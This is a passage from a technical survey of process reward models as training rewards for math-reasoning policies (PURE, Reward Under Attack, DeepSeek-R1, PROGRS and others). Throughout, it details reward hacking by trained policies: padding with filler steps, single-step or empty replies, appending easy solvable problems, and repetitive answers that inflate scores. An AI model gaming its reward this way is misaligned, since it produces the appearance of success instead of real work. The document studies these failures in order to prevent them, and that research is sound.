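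Gao and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent except for greedy decoding on Qwen2-Math-7B, but there are a few other exceptions. For Qwen2-7B, pass@16 on MATH was 83.22% with the PRM and 83.40% without it, and greedy accuracy on GSM8K was 87.64% with it and 87.72% without. For most of these policies, the repaired PRM added little to a reward that already worked, and labeling its training data took a lot of compute because each step required eight completions.

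### The minimum in place of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noted that best-of-N often judges a solution by its lowest step score, while reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the sum of the scores. Their method, PURE, trains the policy to maximise the lowest score instead. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its return, which is also the lowest score from that step onwards. Steps after w get a return of 0.

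In the running example, the minimum is 0.8 for both the honest and the padded solution. Ten more steps at 0.9 can't raise it.

PURE achieves this by changing the rewards and leaving the rest of the training code alone. Each score s(i) becomes

s*(i) = s(i) · e^(−s(i)/T) / Σⱼ e^(−s(j)/T)

The fraction is a weight, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1. Lower scores get larger weights, and the temperature T controls how much larger. A step that scores d above the lowest step has e^(−d/T) times the lowest step's weight. As T approaches 0, this factor approaches 0 for every d above 0. The lowest step's weight then approaches 1, the other weights approach 0, and the sum of the new rewards approaches the minimum step score.

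At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the formula only approximates the minimum. The honest solution totals 0.852 and the padded one 0.883, so padding still has a slight advantage. At T = 0.01, both total 0.800. But the exact minimum isn't necessarily the best choice. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 42.8% at T = 0.01, 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at T = 1. According to the caption, these runs combined the PRM with an answer check, but all five scores at T = 0.1 are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the PRM alone, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

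### One solution under both rules

The PURE paper works through a nine-step solution from training. The first three steps only plan the work, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. This PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The table shows each step's return before the training algorithm subtracts a baseline. The last column applies the formula at T = 0.1, while the paper's illustration uses T = 1.

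| Step | Score | Sum | Minimum form, T = 1 | Minimum form, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
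| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, including the sound fourth step. A policy trained this way learns to plan and then stop. Under the minimum form, training makes every step less likely, as it would if an answer check had rejected the solution.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the minimum form penalises the first wrong step most, which is true at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the setting they trained with, the five steps up to and including the first mistake all get nearly the same penalty, so the penalties are much less useful for locating the mistake. The minimum form's advantage over an answer check may instead be that it distinguishes between failed solutions. If eight solutions to one problem all fail, an answer check gives each of them 0 and the policy learns nothing from them, but their lowest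 step scores will usually differ.

The example also helps explain why the two teams saw different failures under the same rule. In the 2024 runs every score was positive, so any extra step added reward and the policy produced filler. With PURE's scorer a wrong step lowers the total, so the safest way to get a high total is to write steps that make no claims that could be wrong.

### PURE's results

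The team trained its PRM on PRM800K's human labels and tested it on three policies, using about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. For each problem, the policy wrote eight solutions, and training compared each solution's reward with the average reward of the other seven. One set of runs used an answer check on every problem, another used only the PRM, and a third used the PRM on every problem plus an answer check on a random tenth of them.

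With summed rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, whether or not the answer check was used on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum form, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. Runs that used the PRM matched the answer-check run's accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training steps.

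| Policy | Before training | Answer check | PRM only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The mixture's 53.3% average depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, which has 40 competition problems. The mixture solved 33 of them and the answer-check run solved 24. Those nine problems account for 4.5 points of the mixture's 5-point lead. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and the answer-check run 45.3%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence for the mixture, because its 3.8-point lead comes in roughly equal parts from four of the five benchmarks. All these scores are from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes runs that later collapsed look better than they ended up.

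Training with only the PRM's scores as reward used no answers directly, but the PRM had probably been trained on human-labelled solutions to nearly all the same problems, since PRM800K covers 12,000 of MATH's 12,500. A PRM might be less reliable on problems without human-labelled solutions.

The minimum form performed similarly with four ways of computing advantages, including PPO's value model and GRPO, for the first 150 training steps. One of the simpler ones, REINFORCE++, became unstable around step 220.

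### Three ways to exploit the scores

Cheng and colleagues sorted the reward hacking they saw into three types, each with a different cause.

The first is thinking without solving, which the summed rewards produced. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12, the policy wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value". It named several identities but never substituted any numbers.

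The second is the one-step answer, in which the policy writes its whole solution as a single step. The PRM treats a blank line as the boundary between steps, so the policy only has to leave out blank lines. One such solution placed a triangle on a coordinate grid, got the positions wrong and arrived at √545 for a length that should be 30. An early version of the baseline caused this by subtracting the other solutions' average reward per step once for every step in a solution. Suppose several solutions each have a total reward of 0.8, and the baseline is 0.2 per step. A four-step solution ends up with 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, and a one-step solution with 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The team fixed this with a baseline that ignores the number of steps.

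The third type is the empty answer. The policy outputs "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and the PRM scores it highly. This kind of PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Thank you." contains no mistake, and the score can't take into account that the solution ends there.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score stops padding but rewards the policy for leaving out work. The next table shows the two earlier solutions and a reply with one empty step, scored at 0.9.

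| Rule | Honest, 4 steps | Padded, 14 steps | One empty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.9 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.54 | −1.59 | −0.11 |
| Clip, η = 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

PURE's rule scores a solution by its lowest step score. Each further step can lower that minimum but not raise it, so the empty reply beats the honest solution. Delta gives the empty reply no reward because its only step is also its last. Clip favors neither reply, so the answer check determines which one scores higher. Clip and Delta, the 2024 repairs, were designed for use with an answer check on every problem, while PURE's rule had to provide most of the training signal on its own.

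Every PURE run that used the PRM as its only reward eventually led to reward hacking. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, hacking began at step 270, when the share of right answers dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. The team considers this unavoidable for PRMs that read only the preceding text. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems kept Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training stable.

### Collapse from repetitive right answers

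An answer check can also reward long, repetitive solutions. In a Qwen2.5-7B run with doubled step rewards and an answer check on a tenth of the problems, training went well for 360 training steps, each a single policy update. Some wrong solutions were long and repetitive during this period, but they did no harm because they earned little. At training step 361, the first long and highly repetitive solutions passed the answer check. By training step 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed. Afterwards, both right and wrong solutions ran to the length limit.

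The check compares final answers, so repetition doesn't affect whether a solution passes. The PRM didn't penalize repetition either, presumably because PRM800K contains no repetitive solutions and a repeated true statement is still true.

The team then tried giving these repetitive solutions a reward of 0, detecting repetition by looking for identical stretches of text within a solution. This didn't help much, because the policy began to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the measure missed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the repetitive samples. The timing fits this explanation well, but the only intervention that could have confirmed it failed, and it would also have failed if the collapse had another cause.

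### Later runs with step rewards

Changing the reward formula tends to change how the policy exploits it. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a generative PRM and tried several rewards. In one, the share of steps judged correct made up 40% of the reward, and the policy responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. If three of four steps are correct, the share is 75%, but adding ten trivial correct steps raises it to 93%. When another reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, the policy put the entire solution into one step. The most accurate version used the step verdicts only to decide which steps shared in the solution's reward or penalty, without changing the total, but it also needed a penalty on the number of steps.

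Summing step scores isn't always harmful. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, but only on problems where every sampled solution fails the answer check. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way solved 41.6% of MATH500, compared with 39.8% when trained on the answer check alone. It solved 38.4% when the sum left out later scores, and 34.0% when step scores were the reward on every problem. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the sums in a group, or rescaling them, has no effect on training. The proof doesn't cover padding, because padding raises only the padded solution's sums.

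The conflict between the two rewards has also appeared outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with step rewards for behaviour such as inspecting the footage. After update 30, the step reward continued to rise while the reward for the finished video fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result.

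In the most direct test of PURE's remedy, training still collapsed. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reran the published code with three random seeds per setting. Its PRM was also trained on PRM800K, but was built on a general 14-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With the minimum form, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. The policies eventually wrote empty or nearly empty replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse for any of the three policies, and in one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the collapse came earlier with the checks than without them.

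The learning rate can't explain the difference, at least in the mixed runs, where both teams used the same one. The PRM is the more likely reason. A small number of answer checks may be enough with one PRM but far too few with another that gives empty text higher scores.

Gadetsky and colleagues also found that the form of the exploit depends on the PRM's labels. They relabelled the PRM800K solutions with a PRM that had learned without human labels, then trained a new PRM on these labels in the ordinary way. With the new PRM, Qwen2.5-7B no longer gave empty replies but wrote complete solutions in a single long step. Other PRMs have led to other exploits when there was no answer check. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that a policy trained with Qwen's PRM ended up writing only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step.

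## Training on step scores alone: how policies exploit them

The policy that wrote only an opening sentence comes from *Reward Under Attack*. The team first edited finished solutions to see which changes moved the PRM's scores, then trained policies on PRM scores alone, with no answer check.

### Edited solutions

The team used GPT-4o to edit ProcessBench solutions in eight ways. Four did not change the mathematics. The other four inserted an invented assumption, changed the numbers in the question, replaced the question with an unrelated one, or removed the question. Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs then scored each solution before and after the edit. The team used the last step's score from Skywork's PRM, because it estimates the chance of success, and the lowest step score from Qwen's PRM, because it looks for the first error.

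| Edit | Average change, Qwen's PRM | Average change, Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swapped question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs ignored changes of style, but they differed in which faults they caught. The team writes that Skywork's PRM reliably penalised swapped questions, with most drops near 0.8, and that Qwen's largely missed them. But in the team's summary table above, Qwen's scores fell further on average. The text and the table can't both be right about Skywork, because with an average change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of the solutions can have lost 0.8 or more.

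Skywork's small drop in score for invented assumptions may not be a mistake. In one example, the edit added "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a remainder problem. If no later step uses the assumption, the answer stays the same, so an estimate of the chance of success should too. But a model that judges whether each step is correct, like Qwen's PRM, should reject the line.

### Two runs with no answer check

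The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from the 2024 AIME. They used GRPO with the PRM's score as the only reward.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, about one of the 30 problems. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning.

When the policy trained only on step scores from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, its reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to 0%. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

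These failures have different causes. Skywork's PRM wrongly gave a high chance of success to solutions that had already failed. Qwen's PRM correctly found no error in the opening sentence, and the failure came from using the lowest step score as the whole reward. The empty replies in the PURE runs had the same cause.

### How much of the gain was style

To find out what the Skywork run had taught the policy, the team took its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

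- 0.246 for the untrained policy
- 0.641 for the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording.

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The team attributes the 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

The split depends on a missing control, which is the score of the untrained policy's solutions after the same rewording. If rewording also lowered that score by 0.1, only 0.069 of the gain, or 17%, would be due to a style the policy learned in training. A drop that large is unlikely given the tests with edited solutions, where rewording lowered scores by only 0.02, but those tests used a larger Skywork PRM and different solutions.

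Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so the other 57% of the gain is not evidence of better mathematics either. Most of the content that raised the score must have been wrong. The 43% is an estimate of how much of the gain depended on wording, and the undeserved share is probably much larger.

The team also searched directly for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked well against the smallest PRM but had little or no success against the two larger ones.

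### Fluency or consistency

The results in *Reward Under Attack* don't support its broad claim that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet it lowered the average scores by 0.85 and 0.45. The Qwen run isn't evidence for the claim either, because the PRM correctly found no error in the sentence.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached a narrower conclusion from similar tests in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Removing the question changed the scores of a small Skywork PRM less than swapping it or changing its numbers. The table shows how the same edits affected best-of-N, measured by average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem for the Qwen policy and eight for the Llama policy.

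| Policy | Reward model | One solution, no selection | Selection with question | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork PRM, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow ORM, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow PRM, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

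Reward models that weren't shown the question kept 71% to 93% of the gain from selection. When given the wrong question, they lost at least half of the gain, and for the Llama policy they did slightly worse than no selection.

Xu and colleagues infer that reward models' scores depend on whether a solution is internally consistent and depend little on whether it answers the question. The first claim fits the data better than the second. If the models did not use the question, swapping it would have done no harm. Removing it may do little harm because solutions usually repeat the important facts. For example, a solution that begins "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" contains much of the information needed to check it, and checking its consistency includes checking its arithmetic.

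The two studies don't fully agree about Skywork's PRMs. In *Reward Under Attack*, removing the question lowered the average score by exactly as much as swapping it. That test used the 7-billion-parameter version and recorded whether scores rose or fell, while Xu and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter version and measured only the size of each change.

### Was the policy too weak?

A more serious objection to the training runs is that the policy could solve hardly any of the problems, so even an excellent PRM would have had few correct solutions to reward. If a policy succeeds on 1% of attempts, 92% of GRPO's groups of eight contain no correct solution. In those groups, the solution the PRM scores highest is wrong, and training makes it more likely.

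The experiment also used only two PRMs and 30 training problems, and had no comparison run with an answer check. It shows that a policy can raise its reward without solving more problems, but not how the same PRMs would affect a policy that often finds the right answer.

Gadetsky and colleagues ran part of the missing test by training on the harder MATH problems with policies that could solve many of them. After training with an answer check, the three policies solved 70% to 80% of MATH500. Their PRM with human labels still led all three to write empty replies, and Qwen2.5-7B collapsed around iteration 30. In some runs it later switched to continuing the instructions in the prompt, with advice such as defining variables clearly. This kind of collapse therefore does not require a weak policy.

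A diffusion language model's PRM score also rose steadily on MATH while its accuracy fell. This type of model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over many rounds, in no fixed order. In *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained the model using the average score from an existing PRM as a reward. At the longest output length, the best checkpoint solved 36.0% of the MATH problems, compared with 39.2% after training without the PRM and 36.2% before any training.

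This result is weaker evidence about PRMs in general, because the PRM was trained on ordinary solutions written from start to finish, but here it scored text divided by decoding round, with a step marker after every 16 rounds. It often returned invalid values for oddly formatted text, and the team replaced those values with zeros. The team also labels the run as its usual training method "+PRM", which suggests that the team kept the reward for right answers.

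### Verdicts from repeated reviews

Some teams have trained policies on PRM scores alone and gotten better results than with an answer check. Rahman and colleagues used no known answers, either to build their PRM or to train the policy with it.

To make labels, the team had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. Qwen3-32B then reviewed each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was right. For each solution, the team kept one review that matched the vote on every step. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the results. The voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for a single review.

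A generative PRM was trained on about 63,000 of these reviews. In the main runs, the reward was 1 if the PRM's final verdict was "yes" and 0 if it was "no", so the step verdicts affected the reward only indirectly.

In the first runs, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The policy had learned to append an easy problem that it could solve to its response. For a question about how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop for coffee, the policy answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and repeated the same multiplication. The PRM gave the whole response a reward of 1. With a generative ORM, training collapsed in the same way, but not until about step 400.

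The team fixed this with format rules. A response earned a reward only if it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training with these rules.

| Reward | Greedy decoding | Average over 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
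| Answer check | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM without written reasoning | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM with written reasoning | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The second column is more reliable because three of the benchmarks have only a few dozen problems each. In that column, the PRM beat the answer check by 3.7 points, but only when it wrote out its reasoning.

Surprisingly, the PRM's verdict worked better as a reward than checking against the true answer, even though the PRM makes mistakes. The PRM may have rejected correct answers reached through bad reasoning, or its verdicts may have carried information from the larger reviewing model. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The team's formula for the answer-check reward also leaves out the format rules, and this omission may have affected the comparison. Training with random rewards did not change accuracy, so further training alone doesn't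 explain the gain.

Voting worked for making labels but failed as a direct reward. In another run, the team rewarded the policy for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers. This worked about as well as the answer check at first, but performance collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The policy couldn't influence the votes used to make labels in this way, because a separate model had cast them before training began.

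When the reward included step verdicts, the team saw the policy split its solutions into more steps. One solution grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later, with the same correct answer both times.

### Tying each step to the final answer

Conditional reward modelling, the method of Zhang and colleagues in which every step's reward is a logarithm that can't exceed zero, makes the step scores account for the final answer. For each step t, the PRM predicts h(t), the probability that this step puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The estimated chance that a solution with T steps is right is then

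S = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

For a solution with the right answer, the training loss is −log S. For one with a wrong answer whose first bad step is z, the loss is

−log(1 − S) − log[h(z) · (1 − h(1)) · … · (1 − h(z − 1))]

The first term lowers the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct, and the second trains the PRM to identify where the solution failed. An ordinary PRM learns each step label separately, so the product of its scores may not match the outcome.

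Suppose a four-step solution has h values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20. S is 0.27, and the step rewards, log(1 − h), are −0.05, −0.11, −0.92 and −0.22. They add up to −1.30, which is log S. Most of the penalty falls on the third step.

Zhang and colleagues trained this PRM on Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from known answers, so only the reinforcement learning used no known answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several different rewards. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.5% with conditional rewards, 43.7% with an answer check, 42.2% with PURE's minimum rule and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM.

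The policy with conditional rewards led the answer-check policy by 4.9 points, but 3.3 of those points came from two small exams, the 2024 and 2025 AIME. It solved 20 of the 60 problems in total on those exams, and the answer-check policy solved 14. On the three largest benchmarks, the lead was between 1.3 and 1.6 points.

The ordinary PRM led to long, repetitive responses. In one of the team's examples of reward hacking, the response to a question about how many residents of a town own four items ended with repeated requests to find the maximum and minimum of a function. The conditional rewards didn't produce this behaviour.

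Both the new training loss and the logarithm seem to matter. Taking logarithms of an ordinary PRM's scores shortened responses and gave 71.4% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 77.8% for the full method. Using 1 − h as the reward, without the logarithm, also gave 71.4% and very short responses.

Like any sum of log-probabilities, this reward can still be higher for an empty reply than for an honest solution. Zhang and colleagues attribute their stable training to the reward's link to the final answer, but that link depends on the PRM having learned from complete solutions. A policy would still get a higher reward by stopping after one harmless sentence, unless the PRM gave the unfinished reply a high h.

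### A PRM with no labels

Gadetsky and colleagues went further than Zhang and colleagues by training a PRM with neither human labels nor known answers. They gave a general language model a solution with a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the erroneous step. They used the probabilities the model assigned to these signs to measure how plausible the suspected position was. The model scored several solutions in one sequence, so the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones. They then trained the PRM to choose the error positions with the highest combined scores.

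This PRM wasn't especially good at finding mistakes. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, compared with 67.5 for the best PRM from Rahman and colleagues. But both Qwen2.5-Math policies trained with this PRM for all 532 iterations, in three runs each, without any sign of reward hacking. The PRM with human labels had the same architecture and was trained on the same solutions, but it failed with both policies.

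The next table compares the successful runs to training on an answer check. The accuracies in each row are averages over a different set of benchmarks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Work | Policy | Known answers used to build the PRM? | Answer check | PRM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 43.7% | 48.5% |
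| Gadetsky and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No | 43.2% | 47.3% |

These results show that a PRM can improve a policy without an answer check, at least for the length of these runs. But the policies all came from one family and had extensive mathematical training before reinforcement learning began.

The choice of policy can matter as much as the choice of PRM. When Gadetsky and colleagues used their unlabelled PRM to train Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, the policy began to exploit the PRM at around iteration 100. It wrote one correct opening step, such as splitting an absolute-value equation into its two cases, and then stopped. The PRM scored these openings between 0.94 and 0.99.

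## Combining step scores with answer checks

A policy that writes one harmless sentence and stops can score well with a PRM, but it gets no reward from an answer check, so keeping the check blocks the crudest exploits. It is unclear how much step scores add to the check, because DeepSeek trained a leading reasoning model without them in January 2025.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its case against PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO using two rule-based rewards. One rewarded correct answers, or code that passed its tests, and the other rewarded putting the reasoning between specified tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

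DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, and the paper lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives these reasons:

- General reasoning has no clear unit to count as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training pipeline.

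The paper still says PRMs are good at reranking a model's best responses and assisting guided search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small compared with the computation they added. It adds that these failures don't prove that PRMs can't work.

The claim comes without figures or a description of the PRM, its labels or the reward formula, so it's unclear whether summing step scores caused the problem. "Inevitably" is also too strong, since several teams later trained policies on PRM scores alone without visible hacking. But their runs were much shorter than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which lasted 10,400 steps with 512 solutions each, or more than five million solutions. The longest of Gadetsky and colleagues' runs lasted 532 iterations. A PRM that works in a short run could still fail in a longer one.

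DeepSeek used learned reward models for qualities that no rule could check, such as helpfulness. It added these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because training on them for longer risked reward hacking.

The fixes for summed rewards already limit how much step scores can add to an answer check. Clip and Delta do this with answer checks on every problem, and Cheng and colleagues reduced hacking with checks on a tenth of the problems. Other methods change what the step score measures or use it only to compare similar solutions.

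### Progress under a separate policy

PRMs with automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only 1% to 2%, especially when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues responded in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) by arguing that these PRMs measured the wrong thing.

Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success, and its next step lowers the chance to 55%. Another has a 20% chance, and its next step raises it to 40%. A beam search that ranks by estimated chance of success ranks the first solution higher because of its earlier steps, even though its latest step lowered the chance.

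Setlur and colleagues therefore reward progress, the change in the chance of success:

A(step) = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step)

In this example, the two steps score −0.05 and +0.20. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict this change. Filler therefore receives about zero, no matter how much the policy writes.

The Q in this formula is computed for a separate policy, called the prover. The full reward for a step is the trained policy's chance of success after the step plus α times the prover's progress. The answer check provides the first term on average. If the trained policy were its own prover, the second term would add nothing, because policy-gradient training already estimates the policy's advantages from the answer check.

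A prover is useful only if its success depends on the step. A very weak prover fails after good and bad steps alike, and a very strong one succeeds after both. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one:

| Attempts by the prover | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
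|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 27 points |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 55 points |
| 200 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

In their experiments, too, provers worked best with more than one attempt but not too many. A prover weaker than the policy could also help, as long as it distinguished the policy's good steps from its bad ones.

The tests used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With the same test-time computation, beam search guided by a PAV was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an ORM. This comparison changes both the search method and the scorer, so the gain can't be attributed to the PAV alone. In reinforcement learning, adding PAV rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% and required five to six times fewer training samples. That sample count excludes the many prover completions used to produce the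 PAV's training labels.

### Step rewards learned from answer labels

*Rewarding Progress* needs completions from many intermediate points. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids them by training an ORM in an unusual form. The ORM consists of two language models: one that learns from answer labels, π_φ, and a fixed reference model, π_ref. The score of a whole solution y is

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

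where β sets the scale. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into one reward per token:

r(t) = β log [π_φ(token t | earlier text) / π_ref(token t | earlier text)]

For example, if β = 1 and the trained model assigns the tokens of a three-token solution 1.2, 0.4 and 1.1 times the probability that the reference model does, their rewards are 0.18, −0.92 and 0.10. The rewards add up to −0.64, which corresponds to a 35% chance of a right answer if the ORM uses the usual logistic function. The second token makes the total negative, although no label marked that token as wrong.

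These rewards are closer to success estimates than to judgements of step correctness. The running total up to any token equals β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the ways the reference model might finish the solution, because the probability ratio of the remaining tokens averages 1 over those endings. The running total is therefore a kind of forecast, and each token's reward is the change in it, much like progress under a prover.

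*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term "implicit PRMs" for models that infer step rewards without step labels. In the 2024 experiments, these models outperformed the baselines on MATH and took fewer resources to develop. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to their training did not improve them further, which is less surprising given that those labels also come from checking final answers.

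Cui and colleagues (2025) used the same log-ratio in a training method called PRIME (process reinforcement through implicit rewards). In each round, the policy generates several solutions to a problem and the answer check marks them. Those marks are used to update the reward model π_φ, and the policy then trains on the new token rewards and the answer check. The reward model keeps learning from the current policy's solutions, which reduces the mismatch that had made fixed PRMs unreliable as training went on.

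PRIME partly addresses DeepSeek's objection because retraining needs no new labels. But it still takes computation, because both models must score every solution and one of them must be updated. PRIME also relies on the answer check, which doesn't detect faulty arguments that reach the right answer, so it has no independent evidence for reducing trace error.

### PROGRS and fluent failures

A separately trained PRM can supply such evidence, but it may also give high scores to well-written solutions with wrong answers. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents PROGRS, which is designed to limit this harm by comparing the PRM scores of wrong solutions only with one another.

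For each problem, the policy writes a group of solutions, and PROGRS computes the ordinary GRPO advantage from the answer check. It then takes a PRM score S for each whole solution. Solutions with right answers keep their scores, while those with wrong answers have the average score of the wrong solutions in the group subtracted. The final advantage is

A = A(answer check) + λ · S(after centring)

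Suppose one of four solutions is right, and take λ = 1.

| Solution | Answer-check advantage | PRM score | Total without centring | Total with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.73 | 0.80 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Wrong, fluent | −0.58 | 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.43 |
| Wrong, average | −0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, confused | −0.58 | 0.45 | −0.13 | −0.73 |

Without centring, two wrong solutions get positive advantages. With it, all three get negative ones, but the policy still learns which failure was worst.

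Centring makes the average bonus for wrong solutions zero, but a fluent wrong solution can still get a positive bonus. In one of the paper's examples, the policy has to maximise an expression in four variables. Its solution assumes that all four are equal and gives 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The PRM scores this solution 0.736 and the group's wrong solutions 0.643 on average, so the solution keeps a bonus of 0.093. If every solution in the group were wrong, the answer check would contribute nothing and this bonus would be the whole advantage, so training would favour the wrong solution.

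PROGRS also penalises unsteady scores. It divides a solution into windows of three steps and lowers the score of any window in which the step scores vary widely. A window with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a mean of 0.70, and the penalty reduces it to 0.47.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on the hardest MATH problems. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used only the answer check. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding.

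| Training | Solutions per problem | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 8 | 68.4% | 31.3% | 14.6% | 48.8% |
| Answer check | 16 | 69.7% | 32.0% | 18.8% | 52.0% |
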